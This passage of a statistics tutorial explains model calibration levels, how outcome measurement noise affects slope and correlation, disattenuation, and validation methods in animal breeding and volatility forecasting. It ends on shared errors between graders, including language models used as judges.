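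Published advice differs on whether the average error matters when a model is validated on data from the same population as the development data. The 2019 paper treats it as irrelevant there, because the average prediction will match the event rate. Stevens and Poppe want researchers to demonstrate this, since not every machine learning method guarantees it. They have the better argument. For example, a developer who duplicates rare events in the training data to give them more weight will usually get predictions that are much too high on average, even for patients from the same hospital.

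### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels, each of which requires everything that the previous one does.

| Level | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | Compare the two, or fit the intercept with the slope fixed at one |
| Weak | The intercept is zero and the logistic slope is one | Logistic regression of the outcome on the predicted log-odds |
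| Moderate | Among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The event rate equals the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values | Compare the two for each combination |

So far, "calibrated" has meant moderately calibrated. The calibration curve plots the event rate at each predicted risk, and for a moderately calibrated model it follows the 45-degree line.

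Van Calster and colleagues call the second level weak for two reasons. The slope and intercept reduce the curve to two numbers, so they can miss its bends. Ordinary logistic regression also always passes this test on the data it was fitted to, even if it leaves out something important.

Two invented models show what the lower levels can miss. Each predicts a risk of 20% for a third of patients, 50% for another third and 80% for the rest. Half the patients given each prediction are women.

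| Predicted risk | Curved model: actual risk | Split model: women's actual risk | Split model: men's actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 34% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 88% | 90% | 70% |

The curved model is weakly calibrated. The patients' actual risks and its predictions both average 50%, and the ordinary and logistic slopes are both exactly one. Yet patients with a predicted risk of 50% have an actual risk of only 34%. The slope of one depends on including all three groups. The ordinary slope is 6/30, or 0.2, for patients with predictions of 20% and 50%, and 54/30, or 1.8, for those with predictions of 50% and 80%. Selecting cases by their predictions leaves the slope unchanged only if the calibration curve is straight.

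Errors like these can make using a model worse than ignoring it. Suppose that doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 25%, because they judge that the benefit of treating one patient who would otherwise have the event equals the harm of three unnecessary treatments. The net benefit is then the number of treated patients who would otherwise have the event, minus a third of the number who would not. Among 300 patients, doctors using the curved model would treat the 200 with predictions of 50% or 80%. Of these, 122 would otherwise have the event and 78 would not, so the net benefit is 122 − 78/3 = 96. Ignoring the model and treating all 300 patients gives a higher net benefit of 150 − 150/3 = 100.

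Van Calster and colleagues prove that treatment decisions based on a moderately calibrated model can't be worse than treating everyone or treating no one. In such a model, the event rate among patients with the same prediction equals that prediction, so the decision they all receive is the right one for them as a group.

The split model is moderately calibrated, because the women's and men's risks average exactly 20%, 50% and 80%. Its benefit at the same threshold is about 107, compared with 110 for decisions based on the actual risks. But its predictions are wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points for every patient, and it leaves untreated some women whose actual risk is 30%. Strong calibration concerns only combinations of the predictors that the model uses, so the model fails it if sex is one of those predictors but may pass otherwise.

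Van Calster and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in simulations. In one, the log-odds depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, but the fitted model used the biomarker itself. In another, the effect of one predictor depended strongly on another, but the model left out this interaction. Both models had perfect slopes and intercepts on the 10,000 patients used to fit them, but a flexible calibration curve showed the error in each. A third model gave two of its four predictors too much weight and the other two too little. Its curve followed the 45-degree line because the errors cancelled among patients with the same prediction, but its predictions for particular combinations of predictor values were wrong.

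### Estimating the calibration curve

A yes-or-no outcome is either 0 or 1, so estimating an event rate requires grouping patients with similar predictions or smoothing over them, which takes more data than estimating the slope. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it for the slope and intercept, and at least 200 of each for a flexible curve. Even the slope is unreliable in small samples. When they tested a model developed on 10,000 simulated patients, its slope was 1.00 on another 10,000 but 0.75, with a standard error of 0.27, on only 100. With so few patients, a study may be able to reasonably estimate only the slope and intercept.

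Strong calibration is almost impossible to check. Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with four predictors that had three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. In a sample of 100, many combinations had only one patient, so their event rate was either 0% or 100%. Predicted risks and event rates appeared to match almost perfectly only when the simulation used 10 million patients for development and another 10 million for validation. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration "utopic" and recommend aiming for moderate calibration.

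Researchers often summarise a calibration curve by its average distance from the 45-degree line. Distances are never negative, so chance bends in the estimated curve make even a perfectly calibrated model look somewhat miscalibrated. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) addresses this bias. In simulations, the true risks are known and can replace the noisy outcomes. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) regresses each simulated patient's true risk on the prediction, so the slope and intercept contain no error from the randomness of yes-or-no outcomes.

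Another way to avoid grouping and smoothing is to sort the patients by predicted risk and keep a running total of their errors, outcome minus prediction. With 100 patients from each group of the curved model, and events occurring at exactly the actual rates, the total reaches +8 after the first 100 patients, falls to −8 after 200 and returns to zero at the end. The final zero shows that the average prediction is right, and the swings before it reveal the curve. Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, turn this into a test by calculating how large the swings would be by chance. They compared it with a joint test of the slope and intercept. The joint test was better when the miscalibration was a straight line on the log-odds scale, as theory predicts, but could have low power when the miscalibration was curved. Like any significance test,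 theirs will detect even trivial errors if the sample is large enough, so they recommend using it alongside a calibration plot.

Current medical guidance gives the calibration curve priority over the slope. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025) considers 32 measures and does not include the slope or the intercept among the four items it lists as essential to report: the c-statistic, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event.

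### Calibration curves for continuous outcomes

*Regression diagnostics meets forecast evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2023) makes a similar distinction for outcomes such as exam scores or prices. Predictions of a mean are unconditionally calibrated if the average prediction equals the average outcome. They are conditionally calibrated if E[y | p] = p, which corresponds to moderate calibration. The paper deliberately omits a counterpart to strong calibration, on the principle that one should judge forecasts using only the predictions and outcomes, not how the forecaster produced them.

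The two kinds of calibration coincide if the prediction error is independent of the prediction. The calibration curve is then a straight line with a slope of one, and it can be off only by a constant. But if the spread is wrong or the curve bends, the error depends on the prediction, so a researcher can't simply assume independence.

Gneiting and Resin divide the mean squared error differently from Mincer and Zarnowitz:

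mean squared error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcome. To define the other two parts, they replace each prediction by E[y | p], the average outcome among cases with that prediction. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the original and the replaced predictions. Discrimination is the variance of the replaced predictions, so in this framework it measures how much the predictions could explain after the best possible correction. They also separate the miscalibration that comes from a constant error from the rest. The rest can be divided again, into a part from the slope and a part from the curve:

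miscalibration = (mean outcome − mean prediction)² + (1 − b)² × Var(p) + average squared gap between the curve and the regression line

The last part matters in the earlier example, where the model predicted 10, 20 and 30 and the outcomes averaged 15, 10 and 35. The intercept was zero and the slope was one, so the parts from the constant error and the slope are both zero. The gaps between the curve and the line are 5, −10 and 5, and their average square is 50. The square root, about 7, is the typical miscalibration in the units of the outcome.

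The correlation also understates how much of the outcome's variance the predictions can explain here. It reflects only the part that a straight line explains, which is b² × Var(p), or about 67. The discrimination is about 117, because replacing the predictions with 15, 10 and 35 would also explain the 50 that comes from the curve. A low correlation can therefore mean that the predictions need a curved correction, that they lack information, or both.

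To estimate the curve from data, Gneiting and Resin sort the cases by prediction and treat each outcome as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher average than the next one, they merge the two, and they continue until the averages never decrease. This removes the need to choose bins or a degree of smoothing, but it assumes that average outcomes never fall as predictions rise. For the model just described, with groups of equal size, the method would merge the outcomes of 15 and 10 into a flat section at 12.5. The flat section would still show that something was wrong, but not that the true curve goes down.

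Predictions do worse than always guessing the mean when their miscalibration exceeds their discrimination. With a straight calibration curve and no constant error, this happens when the slope is below 0.5, the threshold derived earlier. Gneiting and Resin apply the same kind of comparison to the Bank of England's forecasts of whether inflation would be at or below 2%. As the forecast horizon lengthened, miscalibration generally rose and discrimination fell. At horizons of four quarters or more, the forecasts did worse than a constant probability equal to how often inflation was at or below 2%.

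## Independent noise lowers the correlation and leaves the slope alone

The formulas for the slope and the correlation work for any outcome, but what a researcher usually has is the measured outcome, y = t + e, and not the true outcome t. The covariance of a sum with p is the sum of the two covariances, so

Cov(y,p) = Cov(t,p) + Cov(e,p)

Independent noise e has zero covariance with the prediction p, so Cov(y,p) = Cov(t,p). The slope is this covariance divided by Var(p), which does not depend on the outcome, so the slope is the same for the measured outcome y as for the true outcome t.

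The correlation also divides by the standard deviation of the outcome, and noise makes that larger:

correlation with y = Cov(t,p) / (SD(y) × SD(p)) = correlation with t × SD(t)/SD(y)

The reliability is Var(t)/Var(y), so SD(t)/SD(y) is its square root, and

correlation with y = correlation with t × √reliability

In the running example, the covariance and Var(p) are both 0.36 with or without noise, so the slope stays at one. The noisy measurements have a reliability of 0.5, so the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.60 × √0.5, or about 0.42. Noise doesn't change the slope of a badly scaled predictor either. The doubled predictor has a slope of 0.5 whether the researcher checks it against exact or noisy outcomes.

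On a plot of outcomes against predictions, noise moves each point up or down at random. The points scatter more widely, but if the noise averages zero at every prediction, the upward and downward moves cancel out on average. The line therefore stays where it was, and so does the whole calibration curve, including any bends.

Noise that is uncorrelated with the prediction leaves the slope unchanged, even if the noise is large, not normally distributed, or larger for some cases than for others. If every measurement is too high by the same amount, only the intercept changes. If the error is correlated with the prediction, so that Cov(e,p) is not zero, the slope changes.

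### The cost in precision

These results describe what happens on average, or in an unlimited number of cases. In a limited sample, the noise will by chance be slightly correlated with the predictions, and this moves the estimated slope. The standard error, which is the typical size of such chance deviations, is roughly

standard error of the slope = SD of the scatter around the line / (SD(p) × √number of cases)

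With exact measurement, the scatter in the running example is the part of the outcome that the model does not predict, which has a variance of 0.64. Measurement noise adds its own variance of 1, so the variance of the scatter rises to 0.64 + 1 = 1.64.

| Quantity | Exact measurement | Noisy measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of the outcome's variance explained | 0.36 | 0.18 |
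| Mean squared error | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Standard error of the slope with 100 cases | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Cases needed for a standard error of 0.05 | about 700 | about 1,800 |

With 100 noisy cases, a 95% confidence interval around an estimated slope of one runs from about 0.58 to 1.42. The predictions could be badly over-dispersed or under-dispersed without the researcher knowing.

Researchers can estimate the slope more precisely by checking more cases, or by measuring each case more than once and averaging the results. Suppose a researcher can make 200 measurements. Measuring 100 cases twice halves the variance of the noise and gives a standard error of 0.18, while measuring 200 cases once gives 0.15. If a new case takes no more work than a repeat measurement, new cases are always better for estimating the slope, because they average out the remainder as well as the noise. Repeats make sense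 when new cases are hard to get or don't exist. They also provide an estimate of the reliability, which is needed to correct the correlation but not to estimate the slope.

### Volatility forecasts that seemed to fail

In finance, volatility is how much a price tends to move. Traders need to forecast it to price options and manage risk, but nobody observes it directly. *Answering the Skeptics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1998) examined why standard volatility forecasts seemed so poor.

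The true outcome here is the variance of a day's return (the percentage change in a price). The usual measured outcome was the squared return. The return can be written as σ × z, where σ² is the day's true variance and z is a random number with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The squared return is then σ² × z², which is right on average because z² averages one, but it is extremely noisy. If z is normally distributed, the squared return is less than 0.46 times the true variance on half of all days and more than 3.8 times on one day in 20. The errors are larger on volatile days, but they average zero at every level of volatility, so the derivation above still applies.

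Andersen and Bollerslev fitted a standard model, GARCH(1,1), to daily exchange rates of the German mark and the Japanese yen against the US dollar from October 1987 to September 1992. The model forecasts the next day's variance from the latest squared return and the previous forecast. For the mark it was

next forecast = 0.022 + 0.068 × latest squared return + 0.898 × previous forecast

They then forecast the volatility of the 260 weekdays in the following year. The forecasts explained 4.7% of the variance in the squared returns for the mark and 2.6% for the yen. Earlier studies had found similar figures, including one of weekly exchange rates that found between 0.1% and 4.5%. Such results had led people to suggest that these models had little practical value.

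But even a perfect model would explain little of the variance in squared returns. Andersen and Bollerslev calculated that the fitted models, if they were exactly right, would explain only 6.4% of it for the mark and 9.6% for the yen. With normally distributed z, no model of this type can explain more than a third.

Adding up the squared returns from shorter periods within a day gives a better estimate of that day's variance, and the noise shrinks as the periods get shorter. To see how much this matters, Andersen and Bollerslev simulated a million days of continuously changing prices, so they knew the true variance of each day. The next table gives the results for their model of the mark, then those for the real exchange rates.

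| Returns used to measure each day | Noise variance (model) | Reliability (model) | Share explained (model) | Share explained (real mark) | Share explained (real yen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One daily | 1.138 | 0.13 | 0.063 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Three eight-hour | 0.381 | 0.30 | 0.151 | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| 24 hourly | 0.048 | 0.78 | 0.383 | 0.331 | 0.237 |
| 288 five-minute | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.483 | 0.479 | 0.392 |

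Each reliability is the variance of the true outcome, 0.166 in the simulation, divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. For daily returns, it is 0.166/(0.166 + 1.138), or 0.13. Noise multiplies the correlation by the square root of the reliability, so it should multiply the share of variance explained, which is the squared correlation, by the reliability itself. The forecasts explained 49.5% of the variance in the true outcome, and multiplying 0.495 by each reliability gives the simulated shares to within about 0.001.

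The forecasts and the population slope are the same in every row, and the slope is one for a correctly specified model. In practice, errors in the model's estimated coefficients lower the slope somewhat, as they do in an overfitted model, and measuring the outcome better does not remove that bias.

Using five-minute returns instead of daily returns makes the slope much easier to estimate. If the slope is one, its standard error is roughly √((1 − share explained)/(share explained × number of cases)). For the mark's 260 days, this is 0.28 with daily returns and 0.06 with five-minute returns. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes equal scatter on calm and volatile days. With daily returns, a researcher could hardly have told a slope of one from a slope of 0.5.

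The simulation assumes that the model is right, so it shows only that good forecasts could have produced the poor results. The evidence that the forecasts were good comes from the real five-minute data. With most of the noise gone, the share of variation they explained rose about tenfold for the mark and fifteenfold for the yen, which would not have happened if they had contained little information about volatility. The yen's results fell further below what its model implied than the mark's did, partly because of a few large movements. Without the two most volatile days, the share explained for the yen rises from 0.392 to 0.456.

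Shortening the periods helps only up to a point, because recorded prices jump between the rates at which dealers buy and sell, and over a few seconds these jumps can be larger than the real changes in price. The forecasts also explain very little of the squared return itself, which matters to anyone who cares about that return and not the volatility behind it. Andersen and Bollerslev reply that financial decisions depend on the volatility people expect, not on the squared return that follows.

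### Which accuracy measures keep their ranking

Noise makes every forecast look worse, but a researcher who only wants to choose the best one may not mind, as long as the order stays the same. For the mean squared error, it does. Independent noise is unrelated to both t and p, so

mean squared error against y = mean squared error against t + Var(e)

Independent noise in the outcome adds the same amount to every forecast's mean squared error, so it does not change how the forecasts rank. In Andersen and Bollerslev's simulation of the Deutsche mark exchange rate, the mean squared error was 1.221 against daily squared returns and 0.084 against the true variance, so almost all of the apparent error was noise in the outcome. Noise also does not change rankings by the share of variance explained, because it multiplies each share by the same reliability.

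Many other measures of accuracy do not have this property. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, examined nine measures that researchers had used for volatility forecasts. Only two reliably keep their ranking when the measured outcome is noisy but right on average. One is the mean squared error, and the other, known as QLIKE, is the average of

log(p) + y/p

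QLIKE multiplies the outcome by a function of the forecast but does not square, log or otherwise transform it, so noise that averages zero drops out. The squared error does contain y², but that term is the same for every forecast.

The mean absolute error is a common alternative because extreme days affect it less. It is smallest when the forecast is the median of the squared return, which is far below the average. With normally distributed returns, a forecast of 0.45 times the true variance therefore scores better than the true variance. Another common method takes square roots of the forecast and the squared return before calculating the squared error. This favours a forecast of 0.64 times the true variance. For typical daily returns, Patton calculates that a standard significance test would be expected to reject the perfect forecast in favour of this one with only about 145 days of data.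 A larger sample would strengthen the apparent evidence against the perfect forecast.

Better measurement reduces the problem. When Patton measures volatility from the 78 five-minute returns in a New York trading day, and assumes it is constant within each day, the forecast with the lowest absolute error is 0.99 times the true variance.

Noise in the outcome increases the data needed to tell forecasts apart, even with a measure whose expected ranking it doesn't change. Patton compared two forecasts of the volatility of IBM's shares over 2,500 days. One was the average squared return over the last 60 days, and the other, RiskMetrics, gave more weight to recent days. RiskMetrics did better on QLIKE, a difference that was significant at the 5% level when the outcome was calculated from returns within the day, but only at the 10% level when it was calculated from daily squared returns. On mean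 squared error the 60-day average did slightly better, though not significantly. Noise doesn't change the expected ranking under either measure, but the two penalise errors differently, so they can disagree about which imperfect forecast is best.

### Estimating the correlation with the true outcome

If the reliability is known, a researcher can undo the effect of noise on the correlation by turning the formula around:

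correlation with t = correlation with y / √reliability

This is disattenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. In the running example, it gives 0.42/√0.5, or 0.60 again. Spearman's full formula, for two noisy measurements, divides by the square roots of both reliabilities. To check a predictor, one should usually divide only by the square root of the outcome's reliability, because noise in the predictions is a fault of the predictor. Correcting for that noise would give the correlation of a better predictor than the one in use.

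Andersen, Bollerslev and Meddahi (2005), in *Correcting the Errors*, developed a version of this correction for volatility. They estimate the variance of the remaining noise from the returns within each day, so they don't need a second measurement. For one-day forecasts of the mark, using half-hourly returns, dividing by the resulting reliability raised the share of variance explained from 0.219 to 0.314, which implies a reliability of about 0.70. For forecasts of the ten-day total, the share rose less, from 0.374 to 0.411, because much of the noise averages out over that time.

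Animal breeders divide the correlation between estimated genetic merit and animals' records by the square root of heritability. An animal's record, such as its weight, reflects its genetic merit and its environment. Heritability is the share of the variance in records that comes from genetic merit, so it is the reliability of a single record as a measurement of that merit. The result of the division is the correlation between estimated and true merit, which breeders call accuracy.

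The reliability has to be the one that applies to the animals in the validation set. Selection makes animals genetically more alike, which lowers heritability. In Legarra and Reverter's dairy cattle example, heritability was 0.30 before selection and 0.20 after. If the correlation between the estimates and the records is 0.30, dividing it by √0.30 gives an accuracy of 0.55, but the correct accuracy is 0.30/√0.20, or 0.67.

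A second bias has the opposite effect and makes the calculated accuracy too high. Breeders first adjust the records for differences between groups of animals that share an environment, such as a herd in a particular year. They estimate these differences from the same records, so the adjustment also removes some variation that it should leave in. With 500 animals in 25 groups, the calculated accuracy is about 5% too high. Adding more groups of the same size doesn't help, because the bias depends on the number of animals per group.

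### When the reliability is uncertain

Disattenuation can also give a correlation above one, which is impossible, because it divides an estimated correlation by the square root of an estimated reliability. Legarra and Reverter mention calculated accuracies above one for traits with low heritability.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives an example from machine learning. CIFAR-100 is a collection of small images in 100 classes, with about 500 training images per class. Researchers score how difficult each image is for a model to learn, for instance to decide which images to leave out of training. One score measures the size of the model's error early in training, and another measures how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuates. Both scores change when the model is retrained from a different random starting point.

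Li and Ni averaged each score over two training runs and calculated the correlation between the two scores within each class. Because both scores were noisy, they then applied Spearman's formula with both reliabilities. The corrected correlation exceeded one in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and the lowest was −0.06.

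Besides the near-zero reliabilities, correlated errors may have contributed to the impossible values. The two scores came from the same training runs, and Li and Ni found a correlation of 0.28 between the two scores' errors within a run. The formula assumes uncorrelated errors, but errors that rise and fall together can raise the observed correlation. Li and Ni therefore use the 70 classes only to illustrate failure, not to provide estimates.

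Using separate runs for the correlation and the reliabilities solves the problem of shared errors, but Li and Ni prove that the corrected correlation still has an infinite mean squared error. The proof depends on how often the estimated reliability falls just above zero. If the chance of landing in a small interval there is proportional to the interval's width, an estimate between 0.005 and 0.01 is half as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.02. But the squared corrected correlation is about twice as large in the lower interval, because the reliability is in its denominator. The two intervals therefore add about the same amount to the average, as does each further interval made by halving again. There are infinitely many such intervals, so the average is infinite. The same argument applies when only the outcome's reliability is in the denominator.

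The result holds for any finite number of cases, but it matters mainly in small samples with low reliability, because the chance of an estimate near zero falls exponentially as the number of cases grows. Capping every corrected value at one makes the error finite, but not small. In simulations with 50 cases, three measurements per case, a true correlation of 0.4 and a reliability of 0.2 for the averaged measurements, the mean squared error was 0.52 with the cap and 0.12 with no correction.

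Li and Ni propose a more cautious rule. The analyst first tests whether each reliability is significantly above zero at the 10% level. If either fails, the analyst reports the uncorrected correlation and says that the correction was declined. If both pass, the analyst divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals instead of the estimates, so that any error is likely to be towards correcting too little. Li and Ni also advise calculating the correlation from separate runs if there are only one or two runs per score or if the errors within a run are strongly correlated.

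In the simulations with 50 cases, the rule made no correction 87% of the time, and its mean squared error was the same as without correction. With 500 cases, it made no correction only 12% of the time and cut the error from 0.105 to 0.048. Because the rule often makes no correction in small samples, it can reduce error much less than other methods when the true correlation is high. With 50 cases and a true correlation of 0.8, the rule was barely better than no correction (0.42 against 0.43), while a method that sets a minimum reliability by simulation achieved 0.29.

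For the real images, Li and Ni also compared scores from different runs across all 50,000 training images. The rule raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88, and other correction methods gave values between 0.89 and 0.98. The true value is unknown, but with this many images the correction no longer involves dividing by a number close to zero.

When the rule doesn't allow a correction, the uncorrected correlation still validly describes how well the predictions track the measured outcome, but it doesn't estimate how well they track the true one. A researcher can still estimate the slope without knowing the reliability, although the noise will make the estimate imprecise.

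### Using later estimates as the outcome

Breeders can also deal with noisy records by comparing an early estimate of an animal's genetic merit with a later one. The later estimate is better informed because it draws on more records from the animal and its offspring. Legarra and Reverter call this the LR method, after linear regression. It uses two sets of estimates for the same animals, one from older data only and one from all the data.

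If the model is right, new information may raise or lower an animal's estimate, but the early estimate doesn't predict which. The change is uncorrelated with the early estimate, so the covariance between the early and later estimates equals the variance of the early ones, and regressing later estimates on early ones gives a slope of one.

The later estimate is not the true merit plus independent noise. Like any good prediction, it varies less than the truth, so its error is related to the true merit. But the error is unrelated to the early estimate, and this is all that the slope requires. The correlation needs a different correction. For a right model, the standard deviation of the estimates equals their accuracy times the standard deviation of true merit, so

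correlation of early and later estimates = SD(early)/SD(later) = early accuracy / later accuracy

The method uses five statistics. The last column gives their values if true merit has a variance of 1, the early estimates have an accuracy of 0.6 and the later ones 0.8.

| Statistic | Expected value if the model is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean early estimate minus mean later estimate | Zero | 0 |
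| Slope of later on early estimates | One | 0.36/0.36 = 1 |
| Correlation of the two | Early accuracy / later accuracy | 0.36/(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.75 |
| Covariance of the two / variance of true merit | Early accuracy squared | 0.36/1 = 0.36 |
| Slope of early on later estimates | (Early accuracy / later accuracy)² | 0.36/0.64 ≈ 0.56 |

For the fourth statistic, breeders need the variance of true merit among the validation animals, allowing for selection and for how closely the animals are related. *Semi-parametric validation of genomic predictions and polygenic risk scores* (Bermann, Álvarez Múnera and colleagues, 2025) describes a current program for the method. This program replaces the fifth statistic with the correlation between estimates and records, divided by the square root of heritability.

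Legarra and Reverter tried the method on the weights of 2,111 Brahman cattle at about one year old. They hid a random half of the weights, estimated the genetic merit of all the animals, and compared the results with estimates from the full data. They repeated this 1,000 times, using either the animals' pedigrees or their DNA. These are the averages for the animals with hidden weights:

| Statistic | Pedigree | DNA |
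|---|---|---|
| Slope of later on early estimates | 0.925 | 0.975 |
| Correlation of early and later estimates | 0.550 | 0.668 |
| Correlation of early estimates and adjusted weights | 0.076 | 0.312 |
| Estimated heritability | 0.260 | 0.433 |

The average slopes are close to one, and both correlations favour DNA. But a rough calculation suggests that the LR method and disattenuation agree for DNA and not for the pedigree. The later estimate includes the animal's own weight, so it should be at least as accurate as the weight alone, whose accuracy is the square root of heritability. For DNA this is 0.66, so the accuracy of the early estimates should be at least 0.668 × 0.66, or 0.44. Disattenuation gives a similar figure, 0.312/0.66, or 0.47. For the pedigree, the LR method implies at least 0.28, while disattenuation gives only 0.15. One possible reason is that the LR method relies more heavily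 on the model being right, and a pedigree can contain mistakes.

### Small and closely related validation sets

Legarra and Reverter argue that even a perfect model has an expected slope below one if the validation set is small or consists of close relatives. They calculate an expected slope of 0.94 for 100 animals in families of ten half-siblings, 0.96 with families of five, and 0.98 with 400 animals. They warn that breeders who rescale their estimates until the slope is one may therefore shrink them too much.

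Their reason is that the slope is a ratio, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Write C for the covariance in a sample and V for the variance of the early estimates. Both vary from sample to sample, and they tend to be high or low together, especially when the animals belong to a few large families. Legarra and Reverter use the approximation

average of C/V ≈ (average C)/(average V) − Cov(C,V)/(average V)²

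For a perfect model, the first term is one, so the second pulls the result below one. However, they leave out the standard approximation's third term, + (average C) × Var(V)/(average V)³. Under their assumptions, the average of C equals the average of V, and Cov(C,V) equals Var(V), so the third term cancels the second and the expected slope is one.

A direct argument leads to the same conclusion. For any set of early estimates from a perfect model, each animal's later estimate equals its early one on average, so the average of C is V and the average slope is V/V, or one. This is true however few animals there are and however closely they are related.

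Small and closely related sets do make the slope less precise. Siblings share much of the error in their estimates, so 100 animals from ten families provide less information than 100 unrelated ones, and a single slope can be well below or above one by chance. Even among the roughly 1,000 Brahman cattle with hidden weights, the slope ranged from 0.69 to 1.37 across the random splits when the estimates came from DNA. Bermann and colleagues warn that the usual regression formulas give confidence intervals that are too narrow here, and their program calculates wider ones. *Multi‐Breed Genomic Predictions for Average Daily Gain*, a study of three Italian beef breeds with about 250 young bulls each in the validation sets, accepts any slope within 15% of one. The slope's imprecision, rather than a bias, is therefore still a good reason not to rescale estimates when the slope is slightly below one.

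### What later estimates can miss

The LR method compares a model's early estimates with its later ones, so it can miss mistakes that affect both equally. Doubling both sets of estimates multiplies their covariance and the variance of the early ones by four, so the slope of the later estimates on the early ones stays at one. Regressing true merit on either set would give a slope of 0.5. If only the later estimates vary too little, the slope falls below one, and the early ones wrongly appear over-dispersed.

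Pardo, Legarra and colleagues (2024), in *On the ability of the LR method to detect bias*, tested the LR method on simulated beef cattle, whose true genetic merit they knew. In one set of simulations, the best animals started in the herd with the best environment and the worst animals in the herd with the worst, and bulls did not move between herds. The model could not separate the effects of genes and environment. It underestimated bulls in the best herd by 0.84 genetic standard deviations on average and overestimated those in the worst herd by 1.42. The LR method estimated both errors at about 0.01, because the later estimates had nearly the same errors as the early ones.

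Mistakes in the pedigree caused smaller errors, but the LR method got their direction wrong. When the records of 40% of the animals each year had missing parents or the wrong father, the model underestimated merit by 0.18 genetic standard deviations, but the LR method indicated an overestimate of 0.07.

The method was better at estimating accuracy and the slope. In the isolated herds, true slopes within each herd averaged between 0.94 and 0.99, and the LR estimates averaged between 0.97 and 1.03. An error shared by every animal in a herd does not change the slope within that herd. But when 25% of the animals had pedigree errors, the true slope averaged 0.89 and the LR estimate 0.96, so the method detected less than half of the over-dispersion.

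## Measurement errors that do change the slope

Like the later estimates in the LR method, any measured outcome can share some of the prediction's errors. Since y = t + e,

slope against y = slope against t + Cov(e,p)/Var(p)

The last term is zero for independent noise but not for a shared error, which is correlated with the prediction. Suppose the predictions in the running example still have a variance of 0.36, but their slope against the true outcome is 0.80, so they are over-dispersed. If the measurement error has a covariance of 0.09 with the predictions, it adds 0.09/0.36 = 0.25, and the measured slope is 1.05. A researcher who stretched the predictions to bring the measured slope to 1 would make them worse. Collecting more cases would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value, 1.05.

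### Graders who know the prediction

A grader who sees a prediction before judging the outcome may lean towards it. Suppose that the recorded grade is a weighted average, with weight w on the prediction and 1 − w on the true outcome. Then

slope against y = (1 − w) × slope against t + w

If a grader records a weighted average of the prediction and the true outcome, the slope moves towards one from either side. With equal weights, a true slope of 0.5 becomes 0.75, and a true slope of 2 becomes 1.5. The correlation rises too. For the predictions with a true slope of 0.80, equal weights raise the slope to 0.90 and the correlation from 0.48 to 0.78. If the grader copied the predictions, the slope and correlation would both be one for any model.

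Medical trials have the same problem when the measurement error depends on the treatment, which corresponds to the prediction. In *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) start from a trial in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 g/L. They then simulate an instrument that reads 5% too high, but only for the women who took iron. The apparent effect almost doubles, to 13.3 g/L, because 5% of a typical level of about 120 g/L is 6 g/L. Confidence intervals do not reveal such errors. In the simulations of self-reported diets in *Effects of differential measurement error in self-reported diet*, nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect between 0.6% and 89.8% of the time when the errors depended on time or treatment.

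Hiding the predictions from the grader prevents this kind of error. If the grading has already happened, a researcher can remeasure a random subset of cases by a better method and regress the original measurement minus the new one, y − t, on the prediction. The slope of that regression estimates Cov(e,p)/Var(p), which the researcher can subtract from the original slope. The better method can be noisy too, as long as its noise is independent of the prediction.

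*Regression calibration to correct correlated errors in outcome and exposure* (Shaw, He and Shepherd, 2018) develops this approach for studies in which the errors in two self-reported quantities may be correlated, as when people feel social pressure to report a healthy diet. Chemical markers can show how much energy and protein people actually consumed, but they are too expensive to use on everyone in a large study, so researchers use them on a subset. Giving people the same questionnaire twice is cheaper, but it works only if their errors are random each time, because a person who always understates what they eat will do so again.

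### Outcomes graded by a model

A language model can share a predictor's errors without seeing its predictions, for example because both learned from the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, versus 33% expected by chance. This agreement was more common between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

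Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the grader's company, because mistakes they shared with the grader counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because the grader marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

They also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and measured each model's error as the difference from a human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. But any mistake in the human rating becomes part of both models' errors, so some of this correlation may come from those mistakes.

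Using more graders doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. If every pair has the same correlation, n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21)

independent ones. This gives 3.5 for ten judges, and it can never exceed 4.8. Averaging removes the errors that each judge makes alone, but any error that all the judges share with the predictor remains, and so does its effect on the slope.

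Shared errors also make graders look more reliable than they are. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models and specialised decision models agreed with each other more than with the human labels. A reliability estimate based on agreement between such judges counts their shared errors as part of the true outcome.

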